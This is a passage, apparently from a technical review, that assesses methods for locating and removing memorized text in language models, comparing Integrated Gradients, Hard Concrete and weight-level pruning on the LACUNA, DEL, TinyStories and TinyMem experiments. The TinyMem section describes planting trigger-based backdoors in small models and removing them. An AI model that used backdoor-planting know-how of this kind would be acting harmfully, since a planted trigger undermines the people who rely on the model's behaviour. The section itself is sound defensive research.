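None of the existing methods concentrated its changes in the right weights, and the same was true for the other details and the smaller model. The oracle's AUC was high because it was given the right weights. MemFlex matched the oracle in the last three columns even though its AUC was at chance, so judging by these outputs alone, it would seem to have found the stored addresses.

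A further test separated the two. The researchers fine-tuned the models on other people's details, then prompted them 200 times for each person whose address they were supposed to have forgotten. The models revealed large portions of the addresses after MemFlex and AlphaEdit, and the least after OracleGrad. OracleGrad's advantage was less consistent for other details. SimNPO resisted the attack equally well for phone and licence numbers, and the larger model leaked no phone numbers after MemFlex.

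The released masks would also be a poor fit for ranking neurons with IG because they select individual weights at random. A value vector of 2,048 weights contains about 100 from each group's set. Almost every neuron therefore holds part of every group's information, so no ranking of whole neurons could separate the groups. In preliminary work, the researchers also tried masks made of whole neurons and attention heads and found no significant difference in memorization. Models trained with those masks would allow a direct test of IG under more realistic conditions than INJ provides.

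### Whether the true location helps with removal

LACUNA concludes that precise localization makes removal more robust. It does not report a control that restricts the same unlearning procedure to a random set of weights of equal size. The oracle's success might therefore come from limiting how many weights change, regardless of which ones.

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, ran a control of this kind on two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. They first trained each model on questions and answers about invented authors, then taught it about a second group of authors by changing only a random 10% of its value vectors. They then tried to remove what it had learned about the second group with four unlearning methods, changing either the same 10% or a different random 10%.

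Unlearning in the correct vectors worked no measurably better than unlearning in random ones, and none of the 16 comparisons was close to statistical significance. With one method on Llama 3.1 8B, for example, a combined score for forgetting and retention was 0.619 in the correct vectors and 0.625 in the random ones. Lee and colleagues suggest that a model can forget through changes in many different places. If so, successful unlearning, like a successful edit, can't validate a ranking of neurons.

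The two studies may disagree because they stored the information the model should keep in different places. In LACUNA, that information is in separate weights from the information to forget, so restricting changes to the correct weights protects it. Lee and colleagues trained information about the first group of authors into all the weights, including the 10% that later stored the second group, so changing the correct vectors could damage the information to keep as easily as changing random ones. They also did not test whether the forgotten information would reappear after further training, the test on which the oracle in LACUNA had its clearest advantage.

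Knowledge is easier to remove from a model when it is stored separately from other knowledge. In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) trained six small models on Wikipedia, using gradient masks to separate biology from other subjects to different degrees. With two unlearning methods, for the same amount of forgetting, removing biology did about a quarter as much harm to other knowledge in the most separated models as in the ordinary model. With a third method, the benefit was small. LACUNA uses similar masks to control where its models store private details, so those details may be easier to remove cleanly than text that a model memorized without such masks.

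## Passages memorized during pretraining

Chang and colleagues built a second benchmark, DEL (for deletion), from passages that models had memorized during pretraining. Unlike in INJ, the neurons that store each passage are not known in advance, so the researchers can only test a method by ablating the neurons it ranks highest for a passage and measuring the effect on that passage and on other text.

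### The passages

Chang and colleagues randomly sampled 102,400 sequences from the Pythia models' training data and looked for passages that met their test for memorization. Between 500 and 1,000 passed for each model, at most 1% of the sequences, and they kept 505 for each of the models with 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. EleutherAI had already removed duplicates from this version of the corpus, but many near-copies remained, so Chang and colleagues kept only the best-memorized version of each passage.

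The same kind of search found fewer than ten passages for GPT-2 XL, probably because OpenAI had cleaned its training data carefully. The researchers therefore collected 105 passages by hand, including famous poems and ordered lists. They adjusted the split between prefix and suffix by trial and error until the model recited each passage well. In each of the three sets, they used five passages for tuning and the rest for testing.

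The published examples for Pythia are mostly web boilerplate, such as a science writer's biography, a publisher's address and sales notice, and a donation appeal from an online school. Those for GPT-2 XL include "The Road Not Taken", the opening of Genesis and the signs of the zodiac in order. All of this is real text, though much of it follows a template. DEL contains no random canaries, so it cannot be used to replicate the contrast Ghosal and colleagues found between canaries and stories. It can be used to measure how well IG works on text that models have memorized in practice.

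### What DEL measures

The researchers rank the neurons for one passage at a time and ablate the top 0.1% or 0.5% in every layer except the bottom one. That is about 500 or 2,500 neurons in Pythia 6.9B, and 300 or 1,500 in GPT-2 XL. They mainly measure accuracy, the share of suffix tokens that the model predicts correctly when given the true text up to each point. Before ablation, accuracy was about 99% in all three models. They also count the single-character edits needed to turn the predicted suffix into the true one.

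They take both measurements on the target passage and on all the other memorized passages in the set. If the chosen neurons are specific to the target, the other passages should stay memorized. Finally, they measure perplexity on 2,048 random samples of Pythia's training corpus. Perplexity started at 5.24 for Pythia 6.9B, 5.58 for Pythia 2.8B and 10.18 for GPT-2 XL.

### IG against Hard Concrete

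The table compares IG with Hard Concrete, the pruning method that found the most injected neurons in the Pythia models. Accuracy figures are falls in percentage points. The last column is a new calculation from the original study's published, rounded figures. It divides the fall in accuracy on the target passage by the fall on other memorized passages, so a higher number means more selective damage.

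| Model | Neurons ablated | Method | Accuracy on target | Accuracy on other passages | Rise in perplexity | Target fall ÷ other fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 0.1% | IG | −25.8 | −2.2 | 0.01 | 11.7 |
| | | Hard Concrete | −34.6 | −2.4 | 0.03 | 14.4 |
| | 0.5% | IG | −40.8 | −3.4 | 0.05 | 12.0 |
| | | Hard Concrete | −57.1 | −4.8 | 0.11 | 11.9 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.1% | IG | −16.7 | −0.9 | 0.09 | 18.6 |
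| | | Hard Concrete | −29.0 | −3.7 | 0.23 | 7.8 |
| | 0.5% | IG | −30.3 | −2.1 | 0.18 | 14.4 |
| | | Hard Concrete | −53.2 | −10.5 | 0.56 | 5.1 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.1% | IG | −16.9 | −2.3 | 0.27 | 7.3 |
| | | Hard Concrete | −29.2 | −3.8 | 0.16 | 7.7 |
| | 0.5% | IG | −32.3 | −4.9 | 0.37 | 6.6 |
| | | Hard Concrete | −57.7 | −14.7 | 0.52 | 3.9 |

Hard Concrete removed more of the target than IG in all six comparisons, and every difference was statistically significant. After 0.5% of its neurons were ablated, Pythia 6.9B still predicted about 32 of the suffix's 48 tokens correctly when IG selected the neurons, compared with 20 when Hard Concrete did. IG's failure on this kind of text was only partial, since ablating the neurons it selected lowered accuracy more than a hundred times as much as ablating the same number of random neurons, which lowered it by only 0.2 points.

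Even if a model forgot a passage completely, its accuracy would not fall to zero, because it can guess many tokens from its general knowledge of the language. Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) report in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* that early in the training of Pythia 1B, the model's top prediction was correct for more than 80% of the tokens in sequences it went on to memorize, almost twice the share for other text. This roughly suggests a floor above 40%. If the floor is similar in Pythia 6.9B, Hard Concrete removed nearly all of the advantage from memorization, and IG removed a little over half. The floor is probably higher in a larger, fully trained model, in which case Hard Concrete also damaged predictions the model could have made without memorizing the passage.

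In Pythia 6.9B, ablating 0.5% of neurons instead of 0.1% roughly doubled the damage to the target passage with both IG and Hard Concrete. The damage to other passages also doubled with IG, but it almost quadrupled with Hard Concrete, so IG, which had been slightly less selective at 0.1%, was the more selective method at 0.5%.

These comparisons favour IG in one respect, because a method that removes less of the target can be expected to do less harm elsewhere. A fairer comparison is between IG ablating 0.5% of the neurons and Hard Concrete ablating 0.1%, since the two then damage the target about equally. In Pythia 2.8B, IG still did less harm, lowering accuracy on other passages by 2.1 points, compared with 3.7 for Hard Concrete. In GPT-2 XL and Pythia 6.9B, Hard Concrete did less harm to both the other passages and random text.

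IG removed slightly more of the target in each of these pairs. After correcting for this by interpolating between Hard Concrete's two results, the methods affect other passages about equally in GPT-2 XL and Pythia 6.9B. In Pythia 6.9B, however, Hard Concrete would raise perplexity by about 0.20, compared with 0.37 for IG. IG's greater selectivity therefore seems real in Pythia 2.8B, but in the other two models it mostly reflects weaker erasure.

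### Harm to other text

Chang and colleagues conclude that IG is the best of the five methods at preserving performance on unrelated text. IG did the least harm in 17 of 18 such comparisons, which covered every combination of three models, two numbers of ablated neurons, and three measures of harm (accuracy and edit distance on other memorized passages, and perplexity on random text).

The exception is perplexity in Pythia 6.9B with 0.1% of the neurons ablated. It rose by 0.27 with IG, more than with Slimming (0.23), Hard Concrete (0.16) or Activations (0.12). Ablating IG's next 2,000 neurons added only 0.10, so most of the increase came from the roughly 500 that it ranked highest. These probably include neurons that the model uses for all kinds of text. The same thing happened, with far greater damage, when Shaaban and Elmahallawy used DEPN to find private records. The neurons that IG ranks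 highest are therefore a poor choice for someone who wants to ablate as few as possible in this model.

IG compared well with the two simpler methods, Zero-Out and Activations. In Pythia 2.8B, it removed more of the target than Zero-Out, which ablates neurons one at a time, and did less harm on every measure. In GPT-2 XL, Zero-Out removed more of the target but did more harm. Chang and colleagues infer that the effect of ablating one neuron does not reliably predict the effect of ablating many together, as one would expect if some neurons are redundant. IG also removed more of the target than Activations in all three models, although Activations had found more of the injected neurons in both Pythia models.

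### Accuracy and actual recitation

Chang and colleagues confirmed that the Pythia models could recite the passages unaided before ablation, but afterwards they measured only the models' accuracy when given the true text. The two tests can give very different results. Hakimi, Lei and colleagues (2026, *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models*) searched the training data of the open model OLMo 7B and found 6,831 passages that it predicted fairly well when given the true text. When the model was given only the prefix, only 634 of its continuations passed, although this test also required a closer match to the original.

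IG probably stopped Pythia 6.9B from reciting a typical passage verbatim, even though accuracy was still 67%. A model that gets a third of the tokens wrong, even when given the true preceding text, would usually depart from the passage after a few words. But the accuracy is an average, so the 32-point fall could mean that the model lost a third of the tokens in every passage, or that it lost a third of the passages almost completely and kept the rest. DEL does not report how many passages the model retained.

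Hakimi and colleagues counted the passages that survived their own method, which edits the value vectors of selected neurons instead of switching the neurons off. They generated 21 continuations of each prefix, using greedy decoding, beam search (which keeps several candidate continuations at once) and random sampling, and counted a passage as recoverable if any continuation came close to the original. After at most five edits per passage, 24% of the 634 passages were still recoverable, compared with 32% after REVS, an earlier editing method. A single greedy continuation would have missed any passage that only appeared with sampling or beam search. The same kind of test would show whether the passages that IG seems to delete can still be recovered.

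### Addresses, poems and lists

The average harm to other passages also doesn't show which passages are affected. For GPT-2 XL, Chang and colleagues plotted how ablating the neurons for each target passage affected every other passage. Ablating the neurons that Hard Concrete identified for one mailing address substantially lowered accuracy on other addresses. The same happened among poems, Shakespeare and Bible verses, and one small set of neurons affected both the order of the zodiac signs and the order of the planets. The other methods, including IG, produced similar patterns.

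The average fall in accuracy can be small even if accuracy falls sharply on a few related passages. For example, if ablation lowers accuracy by 34 points on 10 passages similar to the target and has no effect on 89 others, the average fall is 3.4 points, the same as the figure for IG in GPT-2 XL with 0.5% of the neurons ablated.

Chang and colleagues offer two explanations. The methods may be too imprecise to separate the neurons specific to one address from those that help with any address. Or the model may use the same neurons for several related passages, in which case no method could separate them. They also found web pages that quote several poems and books together. If such pages were common in GPT-2's training data, the model may have learned those quotations as a group.

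The similar patterns are some evidence that the sharing is real, because the five methods calculate their scores in very different ways. But all five use only the target passage, so none of them penalizes a neuron for being useful to other passages. A neuron that helps to predict a postcode after the name of a state would help the model recite every American address, and could score highly for all of them. The addresses would share that neuron because it is part of a general ability to write addresses, not because it stores memorized ones.

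Addresses that the model has not memorized would be a useful control. If ablating the neurons made the model equally bad at predicting those addresses, the neurons would be ones that help predict addresses in general. Researchers could also score each address against a different one, as Hughes and colleagues did with names, to see whether any neurons specific to the target remain. DEL includes neither control, and its random text probably contains too few addresses for the damage to show up in perplexity.

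As with private records, damage to a related passage is a failure if the aim is to remove only one passage, but not if the aim is to remove all passages of that kind. Selective removal can still be possible when passages share neurons. Hakimi and colleagues try to change how strongly a neuron promotes one token while disturbing its effect on other tokens as little as possible, rather than removing everything the neuron contributes.

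The study does not report how much of the target IG removed for each kind of text, so it cannot show whether poems are harder to delete than addresses. The closest comparison is between the sets. With 0.5% of neurons ablated, IG trailed Hard Concrete by 16 points on the famous texts and lists in GPT-2 XL, and by 23 to 25 points on the web text in the Pythia models. This might mean that IG works better on famous texts. The models also differ, though the INJ results don't suggest that GPT-2 XL is an easier model for IG.

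### One layer or many

Chang and colleagues also tested whether ablation works better when concentrated in one layer. In GPT-2 XL, ablating 0.1% of the neurons in each of 47 layers removes about 300 in total. For comparison, they ablated the 300 neurons with the highest IG scores in a single layer (4.7% of that layer) and repeated this for each layer.

Ablating neurons across 47 layers lowered accuracy on the target passage by 25.8 points, more than ablating neurons in any single layer except the bottom one. Ablating neurons in the bottom layer greatly lowered accuracy on the target, but it also lowered accuracy on the other memorized passages, so that layer probably does basic processing for all text. Outside the bottom layers, ablating even 1,500 neurons in one layer affected the target less than ablating 300 spread across the model.

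From this, Chang and colleagues conclude that a model stores a memorized passage across many layers, mostly in a few neurons in each. The experiment clearly shows that recitation depends on many layers, but it is weaker evidence about where the passage is stored. An early layer might retrieve the next word while later layers only pass it on or strengthen it, and ablation could interrupt this process at any stage. Other layers might also make up for damage to a single layer, as happens with redundant neurons.

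Eichin and colleagues used simulated training updates instead of ablation. At a series of checkpoints, they calculated how much an update's change to each layer's weights would raise or lower the loss on a memorized sequence. In the Pythia models, the lower layers were the most involved in both memorizing sequences and forgetting them. This suggests that DEL, which leaves the bottom layer out of its main results, might remove more of the target if it included that layer. However, in GPT-2 XL, ablation in that layer also did the most harm to other passages.

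DEL also leaves out attention. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026), in *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, studied the same three models and switched off attention heads, the units that work side by side in each attention block. They chose heads that the model did not need for predicting Wikipedia text. Given a 32-token prefix, Pythia 6.9B recited the next 32 tokens exactly for 20,000 passages. Switching off 374 of its 1,024 heads reduced this number to 3,500, and perplexity on Wikipedia text improved slightly, from 6.90 to 6.73. Switching off 374 random heads instead reduced the number to 4,751 but raised perplexity to 17.20.

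Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro selected these heads without using any memorized passage, so the heads can hardly be where a particular passage is stored. Exact recitation is evidently so fragile that an intervention can disrupt it in thousands of passages at once without changing perplexity on ordinary text. Such an intervention would look like successful localization in a test that measured only accuracy on the target passage and perplexity. DEL would distinguish the two, because it also measures accuracy on other memorized passages, which would fall too.

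## Random canaries compared with repeated stories

Ghosal and colleagues trained small language models from scratch and controlled what each one memorized so that they could compare random canaries with natural text. This comparison is not possible with DEL. They then ranked and ablated neurons using Chang and colleagues' released code.

Earlier work gave some reason to expect a difference. Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023) found in *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* that memorization often depends on only about five neurons or channels. They studied classifiers, where a typical memorized example has the wrong label. General patterns don't help a network predict a wrong label, so it has to memorize the example separately. The same is true of a random canary, but Ghosal and colleagues suspected that ordinary documents would behave differently.

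### The two training sets

Both training sets came from TinyStories, a collection of stories that language models wrote in a young child's vocabulary. For the first set, the researchers picked 100 stories at random and repeated each one 128 times. For the second, they attached a string of random tokens to each of 100 stories and repeated each combination 128 times. Both sets also included 20,000 stories that were not repeated.

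The models resembled GPT-2 Medium, with 24 layers of 4,096 neurons and about 344 million parameters. The researchers trained them on about 16 million tokens, less than one token per 20 parameters. They chose the learning rate and weight decay that gave the lowest validation loss, and they saw little overfitting. By the end of training, the loss on the repeated stories was close to zero.

The 100 repeated items account for 12,800 of the 32,800 training sequences, or 39%. No hundred documents would make up so much of a real pretraining corpus. The models must have learned much of their English from the same few stories, which may have increased the overlap between the neurons used to recite those stories and those used to write any story.

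Ghosal and colleagues ran IG with 16 steps and attribute this number to Chang and colleagues, whose timing test used 20. The difference probably had little effect, since raising the number of steps from 20 to 300 had not improved IG on the injected sentences.

For comparison, they ranked neurons with Hard Concrete. They tuned its penalty strength and number of training iterations on five sequences, and kept the settings that gave the lowest validation loss after ablation. This favours settings that do little harm over those that remove the most memorized text. With both methods, they ablated the same proportion of neurons in every layer and varied that proportion.

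### Forgetting and degradation

The researchers measured the effect of ablation with two differences in loss:

$$\text{sequence forgetting} = \ell_{\text{repeated}}^{\text{after}} - \ell_{\text{repeated}}^{\text{before}}$$

$$\text{model degradation} = \ell_{\text{validation}}^{\text{before}} - \ell_{\text{validation}}^{\text{after}}$$

Here $\ell_{\text{repeated}}$ is the loss on the 100 repeated items and $\ell_{\text{validation}}$ is the loss on stories outside the training set. Higher is better for both measures, so model degradation is negative when ablation harms the model. For example, if ablation raises the loss on the repeated items from 0.1 to 1.1 and the validation loss from 2.0 to 2.3, sequence forgetting is 1.0 and model degradation is −0.3. Below, "more degradation" means a larger rise in validation loss.

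### Results for IG and Hard Concrete

Ghosal and colleagues plotted the trade-off between the two measures as a curve for each method and training set. They describe the curves in words and give no table of values. The following table summarizes their descriptions.

| | Random canaries | Repeated stories |
|---|---|---|
| IG, forgetting | Highly effective | Less effective |
| IG, degradation | Generally less than Hard Concrete | Generally less than Hard Concrete, but more than IG caused on canaries |
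| Hard Concrete, forgetting | Partial | Partial |
| Hard Concrete, degradation | Generally more than IG | More than Hard Concrete caused on canaries |

Ablating the neurons raised the loss on the memorized items in all four cases. Both methods therefore found neurons that contributed to the recitation, but only IG on canaries was a clear success.

The researchers write that IG limits degradation on both kinds of text, and that the difference in degradation between the two kinds is especially large for IG. Both can be true because the first remark is about how much the loss rises on each kind of text, and the second is about the gap between the two increases. In an invented example, validation loss rises by 0.50 on canaries and 0.60 on stories with Hard Concrete, and by 0.05 and 0.25 with IG. IG does less harm on both kinds of text, but the gap is 0.20 with IG and 0.10 with Hard Concrete.

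In DEL, IG also did less harm than Hard Concrete in most comparisons, but Hard Concrete always removed more of the target passage. In the TinyStories experiment, Hard Concrete did poorly on both kinds of text. This may be partly because the researchers chose its settings for low validation loss. The models in the two experiments also differ greatly in size and training, so the results do not show which method is generally better at removing memorized text.

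### Canaries have more room to forget

Sequence forgetting is a rise in raw loss, which can be much larger for a canary than for a story, and this affects comparisons between the two. This observation is new and does not come from Ghosal and colleagues.

Suppose each canary token is a random draw from a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, all equally likely. A model that has not memorized the canary gives token $w$ some probability $q(w)$. Its expected loss is then

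$$-\frac{1}{V}\sum_{w}\ln q(w) \;\ge\; \ln V$$

with equality only if the model gives every token the same probability. For GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, $\ln V$ is 10.8. The loss can be even higher if the model expects ordinary words. For example, a token with a probability of one in a million has a loss of 13.8.

A story the model has never seen has a much lower loss, because the model can predict many of its words. If that loss averages 2.0 (a perplexity of about 7) and the loss on a memorized item starts at 0.1, complete forgetting would raise the loss by 1.9 for a story and by 10.7 for a canary. A method that removed half of the memorization in each case would appear more than five times as effective on canaries.

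The exact vocabulary size makes little difference to the minimum expected loss on random tokens. Ghosal and colleagues do not name their tokenizer, but they trained with nanoGPT, a small training library that normally uses GPT-2's. With GPT-2's vocabulary, a model with the architecture they describe would have about 354 million parameters. They report 344 million, which fits a vocabulary of roughly 41,000 and a minimum expected loss of 10.6. If they drew the random tokens from only 10,000, the minimum would still be 9.2.

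It matters more which tokens the loss covers. Each item in the canary set is a story with a random string attached, and the researchers refer only to the loss on "repeated sequences". They also do not give the length of the strings. If the loss covers only the random string, the figure of 10.8 applies. If it covers the whole item, the story lowers the average. With 200 story tokens and 50 random ones, for example, the loss after complete forgetting would be

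$$\frac{200 \times 2.0 + 50 \times 10.8}{250} \approx 3.8$$

The loss on the canary items would then have about twice as much room to rise as the loss on plain stories.

Padding could lower the averages further. Sixteen million tokens divided among 32,800 sequences is about 490 tokens each, roughly twice the length of a typical TinyStories story. The rest of each sequence is probably padding, and the description of the later, larger runs implies that the small runs used it. A model quickly learns to predict padding almost perfectly. If the loss included these positions, it would understate forgetting on both kinds of text, and by more on the plain stories, which need more padding.

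### Measuring the share forgotten

One way to correct for the different ceilings is to divide the rise in loss by the rise that complete forgetting would cause:

$$R = \frac{\ell_{\text{after}} - \ell_{\text{before}}}{\ell_{\text{unseen}} - \ell_{\text{before}}}$$

Here $\ell_{\text{unseen}}$ is the loss of a model trained the same way but without the item. $R$ is 0 if ablation has no effect and 1 if it raises the loss to $\ell_{\text{unseen}}$. A value above 1 means that ablation has also damaged the model's ability to make predictions it could have made without memorization.

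The correction can reverse a ranking, as in this invented example:

| | Loss before | Loss after | Loss if unseen | Rise in loss | $R$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canary | 0.1 | 4.1 | 10.8 | 4.0 | 0.37 |
| Story | 0.1 | 1.1 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.53 |

The raw rise in loss is four times as large for the canary, but ablation removed a larger share of the memorization of the story. If the canary's loss had instead risen by 9.0, $R$ would be 0.84, and the canary would still be easier to remove. The published descriptions do not show which case is closer to the real one. The finding that IG removed canaries more effectively is therefore less certain than it appears, although it might still hold after the correction.

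Ghosal and colleagues make a similar comparison later in the paper, when they test a training method that reserves certain neurons for memorized text. Removing those neurons raised the loss on the repeated stories to about 66% of the loss of a model that had not memorized them. Because the loss started near zero, $R$ would also be about 0.66. So they had already trained the reference model needed to calculate $R$ for IG on stories. For canaries, they could estimate $\ell_{\text{unseen}}$ by attaching new random strings to stories and measuring the trained model's loss.

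*A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) corrects for predictability without a second model. It uses the ratio $P(s \mid p)/P(s)$, the probability of a suffix $s$ after its prefix $p$ divided by the suffix's probability on its own. A stock phrase has a high probability either way, so its ratio is low. However, the ratio could underestimate the memorization of a canary, because the first few random tokens of the suffix may be enough to prompt the rest, which would make $P(s)$ high as well.

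Measuring accuracy instead of loss would require the same kind of correction, because the floor on accuracy that affects DEL is close to zero for a random string but much higher for a story.

### Harm to ordinary stories

The difference in degradation is better evidence that the two kinds of text depend on different neurons. Both models' validation losses are measured on ordinary stories, so the high ceiling for canaries does not directly affect them. If ablating neurons that IG selects for repeated stories raises validation loss more than ablating the same number selected for canaries, the neurons selected for repeated stories must matter more for other stories. *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024) suggested that models may reconstruct memorized text from features they learned for general language. Ghosal and colleagues also prove, for a simplified linear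 network, that training can favour this kind of reuse.

The strength of this evidence depends on how the curves are compared. The ceiling matters a great deal if they are compared at the same rise in loss on the memorized items, but it is irrelevant if they are compared at the same number of ablated neurons. In the example above, raising the loss by 1.9 erases a story completely but removes less than a fifth of a canary's memorization. Erasing the story would probably require ablating more neurons, and that alone would do more harm. The researchers' written description does not specify which comparison they meant.

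The canaries' vocabulary may also hide some of the damage from ablation. Most of the tokens in a vocabulary of 50,000 rarely or never appear in stories for young children. Ablating a neuron that promotes only such tokens could disrupt a canary without affecting the validation loss, even if the neuron would be useful for other kinds of writing. Canaries made of common story words in random order would be a fairer test. They would still be hard to predict, but the model would need the same words for ordinary stories.

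Some of the degradation on repeated stories may come from losing what the model usefully learned from them, rather than from accidental damage. Ghosal and colleagues found that training with the repeated stories gave a lower validation loss than leaving them out, so the repetitions had taught the model something useful about stories in general. A perfect removal method would leave the model as if it had never seen those stories, which would undo that benefit and raise the validation loss to the level of the model without repetitions. The measure would count that whole rise as degradation, whereas a fair test for harm would count only the rise beyond that level.

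### What the learning curves add

During training on the repeated stories, the loss on those stories and the validation loss fell at the same time. The researchers see this as a sign of a close link between memorization and general ability, in contrast to training with wrong labels, where memorization happens in a distinct phase.

This is weak evidence about neurons. Two losses can fall together even if different neurons are responsible, and early in training any improvement in the model's English lowers both. The timing also doesn't clearly separate stories from canaries, because models in the 2018 study that introduced canaries memorized random digits early as well. A learning curve for the TinyStories canaries would show whether they follow a different course, but the researchers plotted only the curve for repeated stories.

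Timing could also affect the comparison. Panwar reports in *For Better or for Worse, Transformers Seek Patterns for Memorization* that models trained on mixed data memorize different parts of it in distinct bursts. If a model memorizes stories before canaries, or the reverse, one will have been repeated more often after the model first learned it, and ablation at the end of training would compare memories of different strength. Ranking and ablating neurons at several points during training would show whether the difference between canaries and stories is stable.

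### Untested conditions

The comparison covers one model size, one number of repetitions and one small set of IG settings. Ghosal and colleagues tested their training method on models of different sizes, but they don't report the same test for IG. Size could matter because, according to Panwar, larger models may memorize data with weak or absent patterns later than smaller ones. Ghosal and colleagues also don't describe repeated runs with different random seeds, so it is unclear how much the curves would change with different stories or a different starting point for training.

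For IG, they treated the number of steps as the only adjustable setting. They did not test a different baseline or replace the probability with its logarithm. They also did not explain how they divided the stories into prefixes and suffixes. The code from Chang and colleagues scores neurons for a suffix, so a short suffix could leave much of a story out of the ranking while the loss still covered all of it.

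Random strings and repeated TinyStories are both extreme cases. A random string has no pattern that the model could have learned elsewhere, whereas TinyStories are so alike that a repeated story closely resembles the text used to measure harm. A news article or a page of code in a real corpus would probably have less in common with the rest of the training data than a repeated story does. The comparison did not include passages from books and articles, but Ghosal and colleagues extend the finding to them on the study's project page.

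An experimenter could create intermediate cases by replacing 10%, 25% or 50% of the words in each repeated story with random ones. If overlap with general language makes text harder to remove, $R$ should increase steadily with the proportion of random words, and the harm to other stories should decrease. A simpler test could use the existing canary items. Each contains a repeated story and a random string that the same model saw equally often, so one could run IG on each part and compare the results. This would rule out differences between models as an explanation.

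*Disentangling Sequence Memorization and General Capability in Large Language Models*, an earlier workshop paper on the same work, contains the strongest published version of the claim. Its abstract concludes that standard training does not isolate memorized sequences in specific neurons unless the sequences are highly atypical. The TinyStories experiment shows only that two ranking methods did not find neurons whose removal erased the repeated stories without harming the model, and a better method might still find such neurons.

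No one appears to have published a replication of the comparison as of December 2026. The closest evidence comes from DEL and the notes to DEPN's code, but it is indirect because neither compares random strings with repeated text in models trained for that purpose.

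## Removing single weights instead of whole neurons

Even a perfect ranking of neurons would be of limited use if whole neurons are the wrong thing to remove. In Pythia 6.9B, each neuron has 4,096 incoming weights and 4,096 outgoing weights, which form its value vector. Ablating the neuron cancels the effect of all 8,192, even if a memorized passage depends on only a few of them. Suppose a value vector is (2, 3), where the first weight helps produce a word in a memorized story and the second helps with plurals in any text. Ablation removes both contributions, but setting only the first weight to zero leaves (0, 3), which still helps with plurals. Weights in real models are unlikely to have such separate roles, because models usually represent a word by a combination of many coordinates.

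In *Mitigating Memorization In Language Models*, Sakarvadia, Ajith and colleagues (2024) compared removing whole neurons with removing single weights. They tested five neuron-level methods (IG, Hard Concrete, Slimming, Zero-Out and Activations), closely following the code of Chang and colleagues. They also tested six weight-level methods, five of which were their own.

### TinyMem

Most of these tests use TinyMem, a suite of small models built for the purpose, with 2 to 16 layers and between 418,000 and 9.6 million parameters. Some of the models train on Wikipedia and others on number sequences that follow a rule, such as multiplying the previous number by 7 and taking the remainder after division by 20,134.

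The researchers planted two kinds of artifact in the training data. For one kind, *noise*, they shifted randomly chosen positions in a sequence up or down by 1, so that 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, 12 might become 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, 11. A model has memorized the noise if, given the first 50 tokens of the clean sequence, it produces the next 50 tokens of the noisy one exactly. Noisy sequences fall between canaries and natural text, because the altered positions are unpredictable but the rest follow the usual pattern.

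A *backdoor* is a trigger after which the sequence repeats a single token. In the number models, the researchers tested the backdoor on sequences they had held out of training, so the test measures whether the model has learned a rule rather than whether it can recite a particular text.

The table gives results for four-layer models. The first figure in each cell is the share of artifacts the model still reproduced. The second is accuracy on clean sequences for the number models and perplexity for the Wikipedia models.

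| | Numbers, noise | Numbers, backdoor | Wikipedia, noise | Wikipedia, backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before removal | 34.7%; 97.0% | 99.5%; 97.0% | 13.1%; 56.9 | 100%; 63.2 |
| IG | 0.6%; 87.7% | 0%; 95.5% | 0%; 64.5 | 100%; 63.1 |
| Hard Concrete | 9.1%; 94.7% | 0.2%; 96.9% | 0%; 69.9 | 100%; 63.0 |
| Slimming | 3.0%; 90.3% | 25.3%; 96.0% | 0%; 62.1 | 100%; 63.0 |
| Activations | 0%; 87.4% | 0%; 96.4% | 0%; 58.9 | 100%; 63.2 |
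| Zero-Out | 29.3%; 92.9% | 99.5%; 97.0% | 0%; 57.3 | 100%; 63.0 |
| Subnet (weights) | 0.8%; 92.8% | 1.1%; 61.6% | 0%; 60.4 | 96.8%; 109.8 |
| BalancedSubnet (weights) | 0.1%; 96.1% | 0%; 96.8% | 0%; 57.2 | 0%; 71.9 |

IG removed almost all the noise from the number model, but accuracy on clean sequences fell by 9 points. With BalancedSubnet, the best of the weight-level methods, accuracy fell by less than 1 point. Both methods removed all the noise from the Wikipedia model, but IG raised perplexity by 13% and BalancedSubnet by less than 1%. IG was also slower. It took 93 minutes to remove the noise from the number model, compared with 6 seconds for BalancedSubnet. On the Wikipedia model, IG took 17 minutes and BalancedSubnet took 1.5 minutes.

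Removing whole neurons instead of single weights doesn't explain all of IG's extra damage. Zero-Out removed the Wikipedia noise with almost no other damage by ablating whole neurons, and Hard Concrete did the same for the backdoor in the number model. Suitable sets of neurons therefore existed in those two settings, but IG did not select them. The Wikipedia backdoor was the only setting where every neuron-level method failed, and the other five weight-level methods also left at least 93% of that backdoor in place.

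The researchers reported only the best run of each method. They tried five ablation sizes for IG and 72 combinations of settings for BalancedSubnet, which gave them more chances to find a good trade-off with BalancedSubnet. *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (Zhang, Shang and Li, 2026) reports very different figures for IG on the number model with noise, with 24.3% of the artifacts remaining and no drop in accuracy. But several IG entries in that paper's table are identical to those for other methods, so the table may contain copying errors.

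### How BalancedSubnet chooses weights

BalancedSubnet uses two collections of text, the memorized sequences it should remove and ordinary sequences that the model should still predict well. It leaves the model's weights unchanged while it learns which ones to remove:

1. Give every weight a random score.
2. In each layer, temporarily set a fixed share of the weights to zero, choosing those with the highest scores.
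3. Run this reduced model on a mixed batch of memorized and ordinary sequences.
4. Adjust the scores to lower the objective below.
5. Restore the weights and repeat from step 2 with the new scores.
6. After the last round, set the chosen weights to zero permanently.

The objective is

$$w\,\ell_{\text{keep}} - (1-w)\,\ell_{\text{forget}}$$

where $\ell_{\text{keep}}$ is the loss on ordinary text, $\ell_{\text{forget}}$ is the loss on memorized text, and $w$ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the balance. Removing a weight is an all-or-nothing choice and has no useful gradient, so the method treats the choice as if it were gradual when it updates the scores. This is a standard approximation called a straight-through estimator.

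Suppose that $w$ is 0.7 and that removing weight A raises the loss on memorized text by 3 and the loss on ordinary text by 0.1. Removing weight B raises them by 4 and 2. The change in the objective is

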